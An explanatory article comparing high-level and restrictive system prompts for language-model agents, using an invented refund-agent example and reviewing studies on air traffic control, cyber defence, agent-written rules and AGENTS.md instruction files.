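# High-level or restrictive prompts for language-model agents: when detailed edge-case rules hurt performance

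## What are high-level and restrictive prompts?

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, through tools or messages, and receives the results of its actions. These agents answer customers, rebook flights and write software. A company that wants an agent usually writes a *system prompt* for a general model instead of training a model for the job. The system prompt is text that the model receives before any request, and it describes what the model should do and how.

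A *high-level prompt* is a system prompt that states the goal, priorities and limits but leaves the model to choose its actions. A *restrictive prompt* prescribes or forbids particular actions in particular situations. Many prompts mix the two, and a prompt can become more restrictive over time as people add rules to prevent failures they have noticed. An *edge-case rule* is one written for a rare situation, often after a single failure. *Over-specification* is detail beyond the point where it improves the agent's results, while *under-specification* is the omission of information that the agent needs and cannot infer.

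### How an agent works

*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In an agent that handles refunds, for example, the model reads the system prompt and the customer's message, then writes a request to use a tool, such as a database look-up. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the look-up and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes either another tool request or a reply to the customer. The loop ends at a stopping condition, such as a closed case.

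In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) express the same loop in notation. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ with probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), where the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) is everything that has happened so far. Their contribution was to count written reasoning as an action too. Reasoning doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, but it is added to the context and so affects what the model does next.

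A system prompt sits at the start of every context, so it affects every step the agent takes. It can only make some actions more likely and others less likely, so the agent can still take an action the prompt forbids unless the tool itself blocks it.

*Zero-shot* use means that the model works from instructions alone, with no training on the task and no worked examples. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), the zero-shot condition consisted of a base prompt and the question, while the few-shot condition added 100, 200 or 300 solved examples from the same dataset. The *ReAct* agents were also few-shot, with one to six examples each. Zero-shot prompts can still be restrictive, and one in the cross-domain study allowed the model to answer only "True" or "False". Without examples or task training, any details specific to a particular shop or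 airline have to be in the instructions or available through the agent's tools.

### Two meanings of "policy"

The symbol π in the notation above stands for a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. A policy maps situations to actions. By definition, it gives an action for every situation, including those nobody imagined.

In an organisation, "policy" means the written rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents with simulated customers, uses the word in this sense. Its shop and airline each have a policy document that describes the databases, procedures and restrictions. For instance, a shop customer can exchange an order only if its status is "delivered". The tools' code also enforces some of the restrictions, so trying to use a payment method missing from the customer's profile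 returns an error. Other restrictions exist only as text. For example, the airline's baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

In a restrictive prompt, the author tries to write out the mapping from situations to actions as rules. There are usually too many situations to list individually. If ten yes-or-no facts can matter to a refund, they combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and twenty such facts combine in more than a million. A rule like "No refunds after 30 days" covers half of all the combinations, whatever the other facts may be. This breadth makes written rules usable, but it also leads them to prescribe the wrong action in combinations the author never considered. A high-level prompt gives the model the goal and leaves it to work out the mapping.

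### One refund agent, two prompts

Take an invented online shop. Here is a high-level prompt for its refund agent:

> You handle refund requests for an online shop that sells household goods. Treat customers fairly and keep the shop's returns promise. Customers get a full refund for unused goods returned within 30 days, and their choice of a refund or replacement for goods that develop a fault within a year. The shop normally pays once the goods are back. Put people's safety first, the promise second and the shop's costs third. You can look up orders, create return labels, issue refunds, send replacements and pass a case to a colleague. Never refund more than the customer paid, and pay only to the original card.

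And a restrictive one, with the same tools and the same returns promise behind it:

> You handle refund requests for an online shop that sells household goods. Follow these steps exactly.
>
> 1. Ask for the order number and look up the order.
> 2. If the customer reports no fault, check that the goods are unused and arrived no more than 30 days ago. If not, refuse.
> 3. If the customer reports a fault, check that the goods arrived no more than a year ago, and ask for a photograph of the fault. If the goods arrived earlier or the customer provides no photograph, refuse.
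> 4. Create a return label and send it to the customer.
> 5. Wait until the warehouse has logged the return, then issue the refund, or send a replacement if the goods are faulty and the customer prefers one. Make no exceptions.
> 6. Never refund more than the customer paid, and pay only to the original card.
> 7. Pass a case to a colleague only if the order cost more than $200.

A customer asks to return a $40 kettle that arrived twelve days ago and is still in its box, because they don't need it after all. With either prompt, the agent looks up the order, sends a return label, and refunds $40 to the original card when the kettle comes back. The restrictive prompt works slightly better here because the agent asks every customer returning a kettle the same questions in the same order.

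Another customer bought a $60 cordless lamp five months ago. Last night its battery swelled and began to smoke, so this morning the customer took the lamp to the town's hazardous-waste site. They have a receipt from the site but no photograph of the lamp. Under the restrictive prompt, the agent refuses the claim at step 3 because there is no photograph. Even with a photograph, the claim would fail, because step 4 issues a return label for a lamp the customer no longer has, and step 5 withholds the refund until the warehouse logs the return. If the customer had kept the lamp, the agent would have asked them to mail back a damaged battery.

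Under the high-level prompt, the promise covers this fault, which occurred within the year, and the agent only "normally" has to wait for a return. It can therefore ask for the receipt from the waste site and then refund the $60 or send a replacement. It can also warn a colleague that one of the shop's lamps nearly caught fire. That warning is probably worth more to the shop than the $60, but step 7 of the restrictive prompt rules it out.

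These are the actions that the two prompts call for, but a real model might break step 7 on its own, or handle the lamp badly even when it has room for judgment. The lamp example also favors the high-level prompt. If the customer had invented the fire and forged the receipt, the agent with room for judgment might well pay, while the agent with the seven steps would lose nothing. Honest customers may also be treated inconsistently under the high-level prompt. Because the model draws its actions from probabilities, two people with the same smoking lamp may get different answers, and the shop's manager won't be able to trace the difference to a line in the prompt.

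The obvious fix for the restrictive prompt is to add an edge-case rule: "If the goods contain a damaged battery, do not create a return label." This keeps damaged batteries out of the post, but it contradicts step 4, and step 5 still withholds the refund until the warehouse logs a return. The rule also doesn't cover a leaking bottle of drain cleaner. A broader rule, "If goods cannot safely come back, accept other proof of the fault", would cover both cases, but the agent would have to judge what is safe and what counts as proof.

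### Five things that "detailed" can mean

Both prompts above contain the returns promise and the limits on payment. They differ in their steps and prohibitions, so if one did better in a trial, the cause would be fairly easy to find. Published comparisons are often harder to interpret because "a more detailed prompt" can mean any of five things.

| Kind of detail | What it might add to the refund prompt |
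|---|---|
| Facts and definitions | "Goods count as unused if the customer has only opened the box." |
| Steps | "Look up the order before you ask any question." |
| Prohibitions | "Do not offer a replacement for a lamp." |
| Worked examples | One sample case in full, from complaint to payment |
| Length | The returns promise, repeated in three places |

Facts and definitions help the agent choose well without restricting what it can do, as steps and prohibitions would. A high-level prompt can therefore be long and detailed, as long as the details describe the shop and its customers.

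*FDE-Gym* (2026) shows that the kinds of text differ in their effect on agents that build systems to a client's request. With every constraint on the task written out, the three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82. When the experimenters described the problem correctly but left the agents to discover the constraints, scores on the same 20 tasks fell by 0.28 on average (95% interval 0.17 to 0.39). Making the request vague, and then pointing it at the wrong solution, lowered scores by only another 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.14). The researchers had expected the badly stated problem to be the bottleneck. Twenty tasks is a small sample, and the second interval allows for a larger further loss. Still, if an author had cut both kinds of text for brevity, most of the loss would have come from the missing constraints.

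A worked example can make a prompt restrictive even if the prompt contains no rules, though the effect of adding one is hard to predict. *BuildArena* (2025) has models design structures in a physics simulation. When the researchers added to the prompt one strong design for a support, able to bear a load of 1,000, both models they tested succeeded less often and built weaker supports. *BuildArena* attributes this to the models copying the example instead of working out a structure for the task.

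Experiments that vary "detail" as a whole cannot separate these effects. *DETAIL Matters* (2025), a study of reasoning problems, puts prompts on one scale from vague to detailed. The study used a model to write very detailed prompts, generalised them step by step, and measured their specificity by perplexity, a statistic for how hard a text is for a language model to predict. This measure does not distinguish between removing a needed fact and removing a needless prohibition.

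In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) wrote five prompts for a model acting as an air traffic controller, each adding to the one before. The first assigns the role and asks for standard phrasing. The second adds facts (the airport, the active runway, local radio frequencies) and prohibitions, such as a ban on narrating its reasoning. The third adds priorities, with safety ahead of separation and separation ahead of efficient flow. The fourth adds strict formats, a list of permitted frequencies and examples of errors to avoid, and the fifth adds sample conversations and further restrictions. Much of the material in the last two prompts consists of edge-case rules: a pilot picked out faulty transmissions in the output of the earlier prompts, and the team turned each kind of failure into a prohibition or a counter-example. As controls,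 every prompt includes the same block on radio phraseology, and the team tested a full sample transcript separately. But a difference in results between two neighbouring prompts reflects the combined effect of several changes.

Adding a step, a fact or any other kind of detail also makes a prompt longer. An experimenter would have to pad the shorter prompt with neutral text to isolate the effect of length.

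### Rules, standards and judgment

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A *rule*, such as a speed limit, is specified before anyone acts, while a *standard*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court judges what somebody did. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for courts. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. Rules therefore seem most worth drafting when they will apply to many cases, which makes edge-case rules the hardest to justify. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates the question of when a command gets its content from how finely it distinguishes between kinds of behaviour. The same distinction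 applies to prompts, which can be high-level and intricate or restrictive and crude. The analogy is imperfect because an agent with a high-level prompt decides for itself what the standard requires as it acts, and there may be no court to review its decision afterwards.

Developers of the leading models have publicly argued for both sides. OpenAI maintains a long document on how its models should behave, the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends that level of detail. A written target lets people tell whether a surprising behaviour is a bug or a feature. A model has only the current interaction to go on and usually lacks full information about the user's situation, so a specific policy reduces the number of separate judgment calls and makes answers to similar requests more consistent. Some questions also can't be settled by intelligence alone. If the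 only rule is to be helpful and safe, the boundaries are left to the model and people have no text to dispute. For example, the shop has to decide whether the refund agent should give a loyal customer their money back on day 31, because even a more capable model can't work out the answer by reasoning.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tends to favor judgment over rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) grants that rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But it also says that rules don't cover every situation, and that following them rigidly produces poor results when they no longer serve their goal, as in the smoking-lamp problem. Judgment can adapt, but it is less predictable and harder to evaluate. The document favors firm rules when errors are severe, when the model's judgment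 may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a fixed commitment would give people a reason to try manipulation, as with the forged receipt.

Both documents mainly concern the behaviour that developers train into a model, and they offer arguments rather than measurements. Their approaches also overlap. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, while OpenAI has a fairly small set of hard rules and a larger set of *defaults*, which users and developers can override. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) gives more weight to judgment in situations that instructions do not address. The high-level refund prompt also combines defaults with hard rules. "The shop normally pays once the goods are back" is a default, and "Never refund more than the customer paid" is an *invariant*, a requirement that holds in every case.

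The best-known advice on system prompts is Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025), which warns against both too much detail and too little. Some engineers hardcode "complex, brittle logic" to get exact behaviour, which makes the prompt fragile and increasingly hard to maintain. Others write guidance too vague to give the model a concrete signal of what they want, or wrongly assume that it shares their knowledge. Anthropic recommends the smallest set of information that fully outlines the expected behaviour, which may still be long. It also suggests using a few varied, typical examples instead of a "laundry list of edge cases", but the support-building result in *BuildArena* is a reason to test that advice before adopting it.

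The post draws on experience with customers and reports no comparison of prompts. Anthropic tells builders to start with a minimal prompt, see where it fails, and add instructions to fix the failures, which is close to how the air traffic team arrived at its two most restrictive prompts. This advice doesn't settle how specific the added instructions should be. A builder who saw an agent refuse the customer with the smoking lamp could follow the advice and add either the line about damaged batteries or the line about goods that cannot safely come back.

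## What happened when the same agent was tested under lighter and stricter prompts?

In an air traffic control study, Ghazanfari and colleagues kept adding rules for observed failures well past the point where most builders would stop. The three lightest prompts did about equally well, and the most heavily scripted one did much worse. Other experiments test the question less directly, and their results are more mixed. In a cyber-defence simulation, the best prompt depended on the model. Coding agents solved about as many tasks with a file of instructions as without one.

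### An air traffic controller under five prompts

The test used the radio traffic of a real flight, a sightseeing tour of San Francisco Bay in a small Cessna. Ghazanfari and colleagues transcribed it by hand into 36 turns, each with a call from the pilot and the controller's reply. They gave a model the pilot's calls one at a time and had it answer as the controller. The pilot's calls stayed the same even if the model sent the plane the wrong way.

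The prompts run from eight short lines (P1) to several pages (P5).

| Prompt | Main addition | An instruction from it, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Role and manner of speaking | Be concise and use standard phraseology. |
| P2 | The setting, and a few prohibitions | Runway 31 is active. Do not invent emergencies. |
| P3 | An order of priorities | Put safety first, then separation, then traffic flow. |
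| P4 | Strict formats, permitted frequencies, corrected mistakes | If a plane is waiting at the runway, clear it for takeoff. Do not send it to Ground. |
| P5 | A script of replies to particular calls | If the pilot says "Ident", answer "Roger." |

P4 and P5 contain the rules the team wrote after a pilot reviewed the output of P1 to P3. P4, for example, forbids the model from inventing radio frequencies, gives 132.6 as an instance of the mistake, and lists the only frequencies the model may mention.

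P5 scripts much of the conversation. It lists 31 triggers, which are phrases or situations to recognise in a pilot's call, and gives a reply for each. For 15 of them, the reply is just "Roger." Many triggers repeat the pilot's calls from the test flight almost word for word, and a few replies come close to what the real controller said. P5 therefore had an advantage that a prompt rarely has in real use, because it was written by people who knew which calls were coming.

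The team ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six open-weight models with roughly 7 to 47 billion parameters. Besides the prompt, the team varied whether the model was given a worked example and the conversation history in its context. Half of the conversations included the example, which was the transcript of a different flight. With its *own history*, the model's earlier replies stayed in the context, as they would in real use. With the *true history*, the team replaced each reply with the real controller's words before the next call. Three runs of every combination of model, prompt, example and history made 9 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 540 conversations, or 19,440 turns.

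The main measure was ROUGE-L, which compares two texts by the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, skipping any words in between. The score is 2*k*/(*m* + *n*), where *k* is the number of words in that series, *m* the number in the model's reply and *n* the number in the controller's. At turn 24, for instance, the real controller used 17 words to end radar service and pass the plane to the tower at Hayward, a nearby airport. If a model answered "5 Mike Tango, contact Hayward Tower, good day", all eight of its words would appear in the controller's reply in the same order, so it would score 16/25 = 0.64. The answer "Roger" would score 0 because the controller's reply doesn't contain that word.

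Averaged over the nine models, the ROUGE-L scores were:

| Prompt | Example, own history | Example, true history | No example, own history | No example, true history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.216 | 0.209 |
| P2 | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.217 | 0.214 |
| P3 | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| P4 | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.220 |
| P5 | 0.159 | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.218 |

With a worked example and the model's own history, P1, P2 and P3 were practically tied. P4 scored somewhat lower, at 0.216, and P5 scored 0.159, 35% below P1. The worked example raised P1's score by 0.028 but lowered P5's by 0.008.

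The zero-shot column with the model's own history shows the same pattern. P3, which gives the setting and the priorities but no script, scores slightly higher than the other prompts. It also leads on semantic similarity, a measure that converts each reply into numbers meant to capture its meaning and compares those numbers. P3 scored 0.487, P1 0.464, P4 0.430 and P5 0.302.

Ghazanfari and colleagues attribute P4's lack of gain to the block on radio phraseology that every prompt shared. They argue that because this block already covered how to say callsigns and numbers, further rules added nothing that was missing and only limited what the model could say. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it by running the prompts without the block.

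### The "Roger" loop

Under P5, the models' replies became shorter, approaching just "Roger", often when the pilot needed an instruction. In the paper's example, a model answers "Roger" three turns in a row. At turn 24, it fails to end radar service or hand the plane over to Hayward.

Ghazanfari and colleagues attribute the collapse to feedback through the context. Each "Roger" joins the history that the model reads before its next reply, and makes another "Roger" more likely. Under P5, when a model's history contained its own earlier replies, its average score began to drop within the first ten turns and never recovered. With the true history, the average stayed level for the whole flight, P5's score rose from 0.159 to 0.224, and all nine models improved. Under P1, the true history made no difference, presumably because the models' own replies had done little damage.

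The first "Rogers" seem to come from the text of P5 itself. At turn 24 the pilot confirms an altitude limit, "at or below 1400", and P5 prescribes the reply "Roger." for exactly that confirmation, so a model that missed the handover was following its instructions. P5 also forbids a bare "Roger" when a call clearly requires an instruction, but this call didn't clearly require one. The pilot only repeated a number, and the real controller handed the plane over because of where it was. When the model had the true history, it gave the handover despite P5's prescribed reply, so some of P5's recovery may come from models not following it.

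The script can't be followed at one point because the prompt contradicts itself. When the pilot says "Ident", the listed reply is "Roger", but a paragraph at the end of the prompt requires the controller's next transmission to clear the plane into the restricted airspace around San Francisco's main airport. That paragraph looks like a late fix, added without removing the earlier rule.

The last column of the table complicates the case against rules. With the true history and no example, P4 scores 0.220 on ROUGE-L and P5 scores 0.218, both slightly above P1's 0.209. So the stricter prompts did no visible harm to the wording when replies were judged one at a time, and the damage came from errors building up. On semantic similarity in the same condition, P4 (0.445) is level with P1 (0.449), but P5 is still well behind at 0.383. Both results are weak evidence. The ROUGE-L gaps are around 0.01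 and the paper reports no significance test for them, while semantic similarity could barely distinguish good individual replies from bad ones. An agent in real use also never gets the true history, because nobody corrects its replies as it goes.

### Does a lower score mean a worse controller?

ROUGE-L measures resemblance to what one controller said on one flight, so a good reply can score below a dangerous one. At turn 34, the pilot, still in the air, announced a full-stop landing, and Gemma-2-9B replied with an instruction to taxi. An AI judge (GPT-5.5) gave this reply 1 out of 5 overall and a human expert gave it 2, but it scored 0.39 on ROUGE-L because it shared the callsign and two small words with the real transmission. GPT-5.4-mini cleared the plane to land. Both raters gave that reply full marks, but it scores about 0.34 by the same formula.

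The measure also penalises some sensible rules. P4 and P5 forbid the model to make up altimeter settings, the pressure readings that pilots need to measure their height. The real controllers had these readings and gave them out, so a model that obeys the ban shares fewer words with the transcript. Such rules could explain part of P4's modest deficit. The ban does address a real problem. When models saw the true history, they picked up the controllers' habit of giving such data but invented the values, and the judge's average score for avoiding invention fell from 2.9 to 2.4.

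No prompt could have produced some other parts of the real replies. When the pilot asked to practise landings at Hayward, the controller advised against it because flocks of birds were on both runways. The models had no information about the birds, and P5's scripted answer clears the plane for the runway.

Ratings by prompt would help settle whether P5's replies were worse or merely shorter. Ghazanfari and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate 4,500 replies on seven criteria, but they report the averages by model and by condition, not by prompt. They found that ROUGE-L ranks the nine models almost as GPT-5.5 does (a correlation of 0.93), though the correlation is only about 0.5 for individual replies. An average drop as large as P5's across all nine models probably reflects worse replies, but a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two prompts may not.

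The light prompts did better than the script, but they didn't make any of these models a competent controller. The models averaged about 4.1 out of 5 for handling callsigns but 2.1 for operational correctness, where the best model reached only 2.86. The human expert's overall ratings were 0.79 points higher, but the expert also found the models weak on correctness.

Only one flight was tested, and its transcript was fixed, so the pilot could not object to a bad instruction. A real pilot would have asked for clarification, which might have broken the "Roger" loop or exposed errors that the fixed transcript hid. P5 also combines many changes, including at least one contradiction, so we can't tell from its score which changes did the harm. The result is evidence against a long script in which almost half the replies are bare acknowledgements, but it doesn't show that each edge-case rule in P4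 made the agent worse. The pilot's corrections might have worked better as three or four general sentences, but nobody tested that.

### Defending a simulated network

An agent in a simulator can be scored on the results of its actions, which avoids the problem of comparing wordings. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a simulated network in which five defenders protect different zones from an automated attacker while ordinary users try to work. At each step, a defender chooses an action such as analysing a machine, setting up a decoy or blocking traffic. The defenders lose points when users can't reach the services they need, whether this is caused by the attacker or by an overly restrictive defence. Scores are negative, so a score closer to zero is better.

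To choose a prompt, Castro and colleagues had a language model control one defender while the other four followed a default strategy. The most basic prompt described the task and the answer format. The second added examples of correct answers, and the third also told the model it was a cybersecurity expert.

| Model | Task and format only | With examples | With examples and a role |
|---|---|---|---|
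| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4620 | −4349.5 | −4307 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2888 | −3219 | −3810 |
| o1-mini | −3890.5 | −3243.5 | −3022 |

GPT-4o-mini did best with the barest prompt and got worse with each addition. o1-mini did worst with the barest prompt and improved with each addition, and the gap between its best and worst results was about as large. A builder who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how to prompt the other.

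The pattern may instead be noise. Castro and colleagues ran two 500-step episodes per experiment, so one bad episode could account for a gap of several hundred points. When they later ran a whole team of GPT-4o-mini defenders against different attackers, the team's score had a standard deviation of about 500.

The researchers used the fullest prompt for the rest of the study because two of the three models had done best with it, although the version with examples and no role had a slightly better average across all three. They chose GPT-4o-mini for their main comparison because it was fast, but that model had scored lower with the fullest prompt than with any other. The GPT-4o-mini team averaged −2547, while a team of agents trained by reinforcement learning averaged −493. The prompt can't explain most of that gap, but it may have contributed.

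None of the three prompts is restrictive in the sense used here. They differ in examples and in the role, and the paper never compares detailed rules with a high-level policy. Castro and colleagues write that they deliberately left out decision rules and guidance for particular situations to see how the models reasoned unaided, and that such guidance might improve the results. They also suspect that the language model they examined treated a piece of information as a prohibition. The prompt explained that restoring a machine or blocking traffic would disrupt users, and the model avoided restoring machines altogether.

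More structured guidance did help in a modified version of an earlier simulation from the same series. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on cybersecurity text. They replaced its standard prompt with one that set out a sequence of reasoning steps, rules for the reasoning, and limits on the output. The average reward rose by about 35%, to roughly 70, and varied less between runs.

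This trial is much larger than the one with two episodes, with ten runs of 50 episodes for each prompt. It favours the stricter prompt, as most tuning would, because Tholl and colleagues revised that prompt repeatedly in the simulator until it beat the old one. They don't report comparing the two prompts on a network that wasn't used in the tuning. The new prompt also seems to differ in kind from P5. By their description, it directs the model to weigh things such as how critical a machine is and whether its activity looks suspicious. This leaves the choice of action open, which is closer to the priorities of P3 than to a list of triggers and replies.

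### Writing rules after failures

The pilot's corrections in the air traffic study came from people who understood the job. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested agents that write their own rules after they fail. They ran two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on eight kinds of short text games, including finding a coin in a set of rooms, reading a map and sorting objects.

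First they checked whether good rules could help at all. People wrote one rule of 15 to 38 words for each kind of game. Adding these rules to the original instructions raised the share of games won from 15.6% to 20.6%, a gain of 5.0 points (95% interval 1.9 to 9.4), and the agents needed fewer turns. So a few well-chosen sentences could improve the fixed prompt. Each one set out a strategy for a whole kind of game, unlike a rule for a rare situation.

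Next, the models wrote the rules. For each kind of game, a model looked at records of three attempts and produced one rule of at most 80 words. Ray and Goyal then tried the rules on new games.

| Instructions | Games won |
|---|---|
| Original instructions only | 16.9% |
| Plus rules from a short summary of each attempt | 11.3% |
| Plus rules from the step-by-step record | 15.0% |

The summaries contained the outcome and the last twelve actions, roughly what a busy builder checks after a complaint. Agents did worse with rules written from these summaries than with no new rules. Rules written from the full records were better but still didn't improve on the original instructions. The difference was −1.9 points, with an interval from −5.6 to +1.9, so it could be zero. A more elaborate method, which proposed and tested prompts over many rounds, scored 1.25 points higher, but that difference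 could also be due to chance.

Ray and Goyal read the 32 rules from this comparison and found that seven gave a usable strategy. Nine were sensible but too vague to change what the agent did. The other sixteen were wrong, malformed, or tied to details of the games that had led to them. Under one rule for the coin game, the player was supposed to take the coin when a door to the south was open, even if there was no coin in sight.

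Testing rules before adopting them did not reliably catch the bad ones. In a further experiment, the team adopted a rule only if it did well on eight trial games. One rule for the coin game passed, but on the final test it lowered wins from 5 in 20 to 1 in 20. The team also rejected an arithmetic rule that would have raised wins from 1 in 20 to 2 in 20. Eight games are too few to distinguish a good rule from a lucky one, and many edge-case rules in real prompts are based on fewer cases.

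Small models wrote these rules, and a stronger model or an experienced engineer would surely write better ones. The 32 rules were also sorted into categories by one person who knew where they came from. Still, the experiment separates two claims: agents can benefit from more instruction, and a failure is often a poor guide to which instruction they need.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers have added a file of instructions for coding agents, called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, to more than 60,000 public software projects. An agent loads the file when it starts work. The file usually mixes facts about the project with steps to follow and things to avoid. Experiments on these files compare some instructions with none, so they test whether adding guidance helps but don't show whether strict guidance does worse than light guidance.

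Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Each task was a real bug or missing feature, and the agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests. The agents worked under three conditions: with no file, with a file that a model had generated, and with the developers' own file. The success rates were:

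| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Compared with no file, the developers' files raised success by an average of 2.4 points and the generated files lowered it by about 2. Neither difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.21 and 0.37), but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (*p* = 0.038). On 300 further tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set drawn from popular projects, generated files made almost no difference to success.

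Generated files raised the average cost by 20% on the standard tasks and by 23% on the new ones. For Sonnet 4.5, a task from the new set cost $1.15 without a file, $1.33 with a generated file and $1.30 with the developers' file.

The instructions in the files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the project. GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens on the standard tasks when it had a generated file. The extra work seldom turned a failure into a success.

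Gloaguen and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which they removed the section on testing from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2 to see what that section contributed. On the new tasks, the average cost fell from $0.47 to $0.37, while success went from 68.1% to 66.7%, a difference well within chance. On the standard tasks, the cost also fell, and success rose from 54.4% to 57.7%, which may also be chance. The testing instructions seem to have led the agent to test more, with little gain in success.

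Much of the rest of the generated files was redundant. When the researchers deleted all the other documentation from the projects, leaving the agent nowhere else to find the information, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average. File length had no clear relation to success or cost.

This study found extra costs, but the earlier *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found savings. With a file present, the median time to finish a task fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the average number of output tokens fell by 20%. Differences in the tasks, agents, or contents of the files could explain the conflict. For example, an instruction to run more tests makes a task take longer, while a warning about a slow test saves time.

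*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) offers some evidence for the second explanation. One of its three projects, a compiler called opshin, has a context file with a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With the file in its system prompt, that average fell to 2.4, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex, the other agent in the study, was no faster with the file. Still, the warning gives the agent a fact about the project and lets it decide what to do.

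Khatri found no measurable effect on success rates over 288 runs. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its attempts with no file and 55.6% with the full file always present, while Codex solved 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. Success rates were no higher when the agent could choose to open the files. But the study had only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates that a design of that size would miss even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time.

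Khatri's analysis of the failures is more informative than the averages. In the attempts that came closest to passing, the agents mostly understood the project but made an engineering mistake. One built an entire optimisation step correctly except for a bug. Another had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. A file of project conventions doesn't help with errors like these, and when Khatri tested the real file on near misses, it never turned one into a pass.

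An average effect close to zero can also hide a large effect on one agent. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without a rules file. Adding the file changed three agents' scores on hidden tests by less than 2.5 points each, but Codex CLI lost a third of its score.

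## How can a detailed rule lead a model to a worse decision?

Codex CLI and the air traffic models scored lower with more instructions, but the scores alone don't show how the added text lowered them. A rule can apply in cases its author didn't anticipate, contradict another rule, or replace a better action the model would have chosen by itself. A rule based on a few failures can be too narrow or too broad, and naming a rare case might lead a model to mistake other cases for it. Much of the evidence consists of worked examples and researchers' interpretations of their own failures, and there is hardly any evidence that naming rare cases causes such mistakes.

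### Rules that apply in the wrong cases

The refund agent has an edge-case rule against sending return labels for damaged batteries, so it has to judge from the customer's message whether a battery is damaged. One customer reports smoke. Another complains that a torch's battery "died after an hour", and a third is returning an unopened torch in a crushed box. If the agent applies the rule to all three, it will wrongly refuse labels to the second and third customers.

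Suppose each case earns a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent handled it. Damaged batteries turn up in 2% of cases, and the rule adds 0.5 to the score in each of them. The rule also misfires in 3% of the remaining cases and costs 0.5 each time. Over 100 cases:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Change per case | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged battery | 2 | +0.5 | +1.00 |
| Other, and the rule misfires | 98 × 0.03 = 2.94 | −0.5 | −1.47 |
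| Other, and the rule has no effect | 95.06 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | | −0.47 |

The rule lowers the total by 0.47 points per hundred cases, even though it helps with every damaged battery and goes wrong in only 3% of other cases.

Suppose a rule raises the score by *g* in the share *p* of cases it was written for, and misfires in a share *q* of the rest, lowering the score by *l* each time. The average score then changes by *pg* − (1 − *p*)*ql*, so the rule breaks even when *q* = *pg* / ((1 − *p*)*l*). If gains and losses are equal, a rule for 2% of cases breaks even when it misfires in about 2% of the others, and a rule for one case in a thousand breaks even at about 0.1%. The break-even rate is higher when the rare case matters more. If the rare case is a battery fire, and preventing it raises the score by twenty times as much as a misfire lowers it, the one-in-a-thousand rule breaks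 even at about 2%.

A small net loss is hard to notice. The builder will check the rule on damaged batteries, which prompted it, and find that it works, but its misfires are scattered among ordinary cases. Even if the builder ran every case with and without the rule, and nothing else varied between the runs, they would need more than 2,000 cases for the average loss in this example to exceed twice its standard error.

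*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides one of the few measurements of how often real rules misfire. The paper tests an agent that controls a robotic arm and does household tasks, some of them dangerous. The rules run in a program outside the model. When the agent plans an action such as pouring, the program checks a condition and can stop the action.

Adding hand-written rules reduced the share of dangerous tasks the agent carried out from an average of 38% across ten kinds of hazard to zero. But its success rate on safe tasks also fell, from 58.62% to 54.26%, so it lost about one in thirteen of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed.

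Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common and how serious the dangers are. In a home where one request in a hundred was dangerous, these rates would mean losing 11 or 12 safe tasks for each dangerous one prevented. That would be worthwhile to prevent a fire, but not a broken cup.

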